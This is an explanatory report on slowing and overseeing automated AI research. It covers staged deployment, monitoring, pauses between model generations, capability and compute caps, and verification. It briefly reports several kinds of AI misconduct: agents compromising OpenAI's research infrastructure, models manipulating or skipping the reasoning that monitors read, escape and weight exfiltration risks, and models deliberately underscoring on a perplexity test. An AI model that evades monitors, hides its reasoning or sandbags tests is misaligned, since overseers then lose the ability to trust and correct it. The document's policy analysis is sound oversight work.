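Under staged approval, a company expands a model's use in steps. It might first test the model on isolated computers, then let a small team use it, and only later let it work across the research organization. Each step takes time but limits the damage if something goes wrong. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest running some automated research systems on networks with no outside connection, so that a model cannot escape or send its weights elsewhere.

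Monitoring can cause almost no delay or a long one, depending on when it happens. Anthropic separates asynchronous monitoring, which examines records of what agents have done, from measures that can block an action. Examining records overnight delays nobody, but an agent may have done damage by morning. Requiring approval before an agent changes the training code prevents that, but the agent has to wait.

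One of the main monitoring methods is also becoming less reliable. Companies look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports a warning from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that advanced models can manipulate this reasoning and complete some complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects AI progress to be "increasingly" limited by confidence in monitoring. That will happen only if companies stop when they lose that confidence, but competition gives them reasons to continue with weaker monitoring.

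*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* considers a different condition for continuing: evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. An auditor might ask a team to predict how a new training method will behave in an unfamiliar case, then test the prediction. If AI had designed the method and nobody on the team could predict the result, work would stop until somebody could. This would tie the pace of research to human understanding, but a company would have to commit to the condition before it became inconvenient.

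### What happened when OpenAI restricted training

OpenAI's record from the summer of 2026 shows how different restrictions affect research. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

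Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work inside the new environment. Some experiments continued on Astra-class models, OpenAI's strongest at the time, but these experiments used most of their chips to test the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to another restriction, which allowed researchers to run the model only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline.

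These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Staff also said they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. Restricting the strongest model therefore did little to reduce the computing going into AI research.

It may still have slowed progress, because an experiment on a weaker model can be less valuable. The figures cover one week at one company and count chips rather than discoveries. But anyone designing a limit needs to know what a company will do with the compute it frees, and these figures are the best available evidence. The July shutdown cut training much more because it affected the shared system, not just one model.

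### A wait between generations

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

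In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation for the leading companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

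To see what such a wait could do in the earlier 17-month example, suppose every doubling of software quality counts as a much stronger model and triggers a 75-day wait (about 2.5 months). The table compares two versions of this rule, with all times in months.

| Doubling | No wait | All research stops during the wait | Older models keep working during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
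| 2nd | 3.4 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| All nine | 17 | 39.5 | 21 |

If all research stops during each wait, the wait takes longer than the doubling itself from the fourth doubling on and becomes the main limit on speed. However good the automated researchers become, the company can't complete more than about five doublings a year, which is less than twice today's rate. The nine doublings take almost as long as they would if progress never accelerated.

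But Amodei's wait would delay the acceleration without capping it, because the company could still use its older models for research. In this example, each doubling makes research about 31 per cent faster, so a company that has to use the previous model for another 75 days loses little. By the later doublings it is using a model two or three generations old, yet it still finishes all nine doublings in about 21 months.

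That delay could still be valuable, since evaluators would have 75 days to study each model before it helped build the next one. To limit the pace itself, a rule would also have to restrict older models or lengthen the wait as progress sped up. It would need to define "much stronger" clearly too. Otherwise a company could split a large improvement into several small releases, none big enough to trigger a wait.

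### Limits on capability and compute

OpenAI has proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that companies agree on the limit and raise it in steps. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

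The proposed yardstick, from Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the piece that actually comes next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are those probabilities for *n* pieces, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ... + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it picked at random from four options. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

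Developers can measure perplexity as soon as pre-training ends, before they teach a model to act as an agent. It also keeps changing gradually after models reach the top score on other tests. Companies could agree to limit how far the logarithm of perplexity falls each year. If the limit were 0.022, OpenAI would just stay within it at its pace before February 2026, but would reach it in under two months at its pace since then.

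Kaplan, of Anthropic, published his company's figures on this measure in December and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a company could stop pre-training just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at AI research. The company could also leave out training text that resembles the test, which would make the model's predictions look worse without making the model much less useful.

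These objections rule out perplexity as the only measure, but it could still serve as an early warning alongside tests of finished models. It would be more useful if an independent body chose the text and kept it secret, because a company would then find it harder to score badly on purpose.

Another option is to cap the compute used for capabilities research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* lists recent proposals to do this. Unlike a limit on the size of a single training run, such a cap would cover experiments and automated researchers.

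How much a cap slowed research would depend on how easily researchers could substitute for chips. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, halving a company's experiment compute would also halve its research effort. If they were strong substitutes, with the elasticity of 2.58 from Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic estimate, research effort would fall by only about 27 per cent, and the company could make up some of that with more researchers.

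Better software would also weaken a fixed cap on compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold effective compute steady, and by more if the loop sped up. A cap on one model would be even weaker, as OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests.

### Objections to slowing down

If one company slows down, its rivals can continue. Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer would mostly change who is in the lead, but expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

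A short wait sets a company back less than a full pause, though. A company with a four-month lead could wait 75 days once and remain ahead. If it had to wait again before its rivals did, it would lose the lead, so a company might wait once without its rivals but is unlikely to do so repeatedly.

Another worry is that rules would protect the companies that helped write them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies could afford expensive tests and permanent inspectors more easily than small ones could. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing every company except one it favoured.

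Lawmakers can reduce both risks by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models and setting the criteria in advance. A limit on capability may even help smaller rivals, because the leaders would reach it first. The danger is greater if officials can grant exceptions in private, or if the leaders keep using stronger models internally while the rules stop others from building them.

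Delay also harms people who would benefit from better AI, including patients waiting for new treatments. Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that society needs them for defence, for example against other AI systems. Kahn points out that it is circular to answer the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and he wants outside auditors and governments to enforce those standards.

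Both drawbacks depend on what a slowdown covers. Nine waits of 75 days add up to more than 22 months, a serious delay if all research stops. But companies could spend that time applying existing models to medicine or fixing security flaws, and the chips would not have to sit idle. In August, OpenAI's researchers needed only a week to find other uses for most of their chips. Rules could direct some of the freed compute to safety research or defence, though somebody would have to check that it was used that way.

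### Checking that others have slowed down

Anthropic describes training runs as far easier to hide than missile silos. The chips have many legitimate uses, and anyone who secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead. A data centre large enough to draw a gigawatt of electricity is hard to hide, but from outside, one running automated researchers looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

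Even a small hidden share of compute could matter. Under the assumptions that gave OpenAI enough inference compute for 20 million AI researchers, 1 per cent of that compute would run 200,000. These researchers would also need chips for experiments, which would make the project larger and easier to detect, but perhaps not by much if small experiments were enough.

Companies that wanted to verify each other's restraint would therefore have to agree on what to count and let a trusted inspector examine it. Inspectors would need records of how each company uses its chips, which models help with research and what those models may do without approval. They would also need to check that the records were complete, for example by comparing them with electricity use and sampling the actual work. Because the same records could reveal valuable methods, inspectors would have to confirm compliance without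 disclosing how a company's models work, which is difficult, as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic shows.

Verification between states would require all of this, plus a record of where the chips are. Otherwise a government could open its declared data centres to inspectors while research continued in a secret one. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend funding research into verification methods, increasing oversight of data centres that automate AI research, and preparing ways to pause particular workloads there. They also suggest that countries share information about incidents and early warnings, which would be useful even without a treaty.

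An agreement would have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic compares the task to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. Building the infrastructure and trust behind such agreements took decades.

AI inspectors would also have to work much faster than arms inspectors. A missile site changes little between visits, but if AI progress were five times as fast as it is today, annual inspections could miss as much progress as now takes five years. Inspectors would need continuous access to chip records and the authority to act on them within days.
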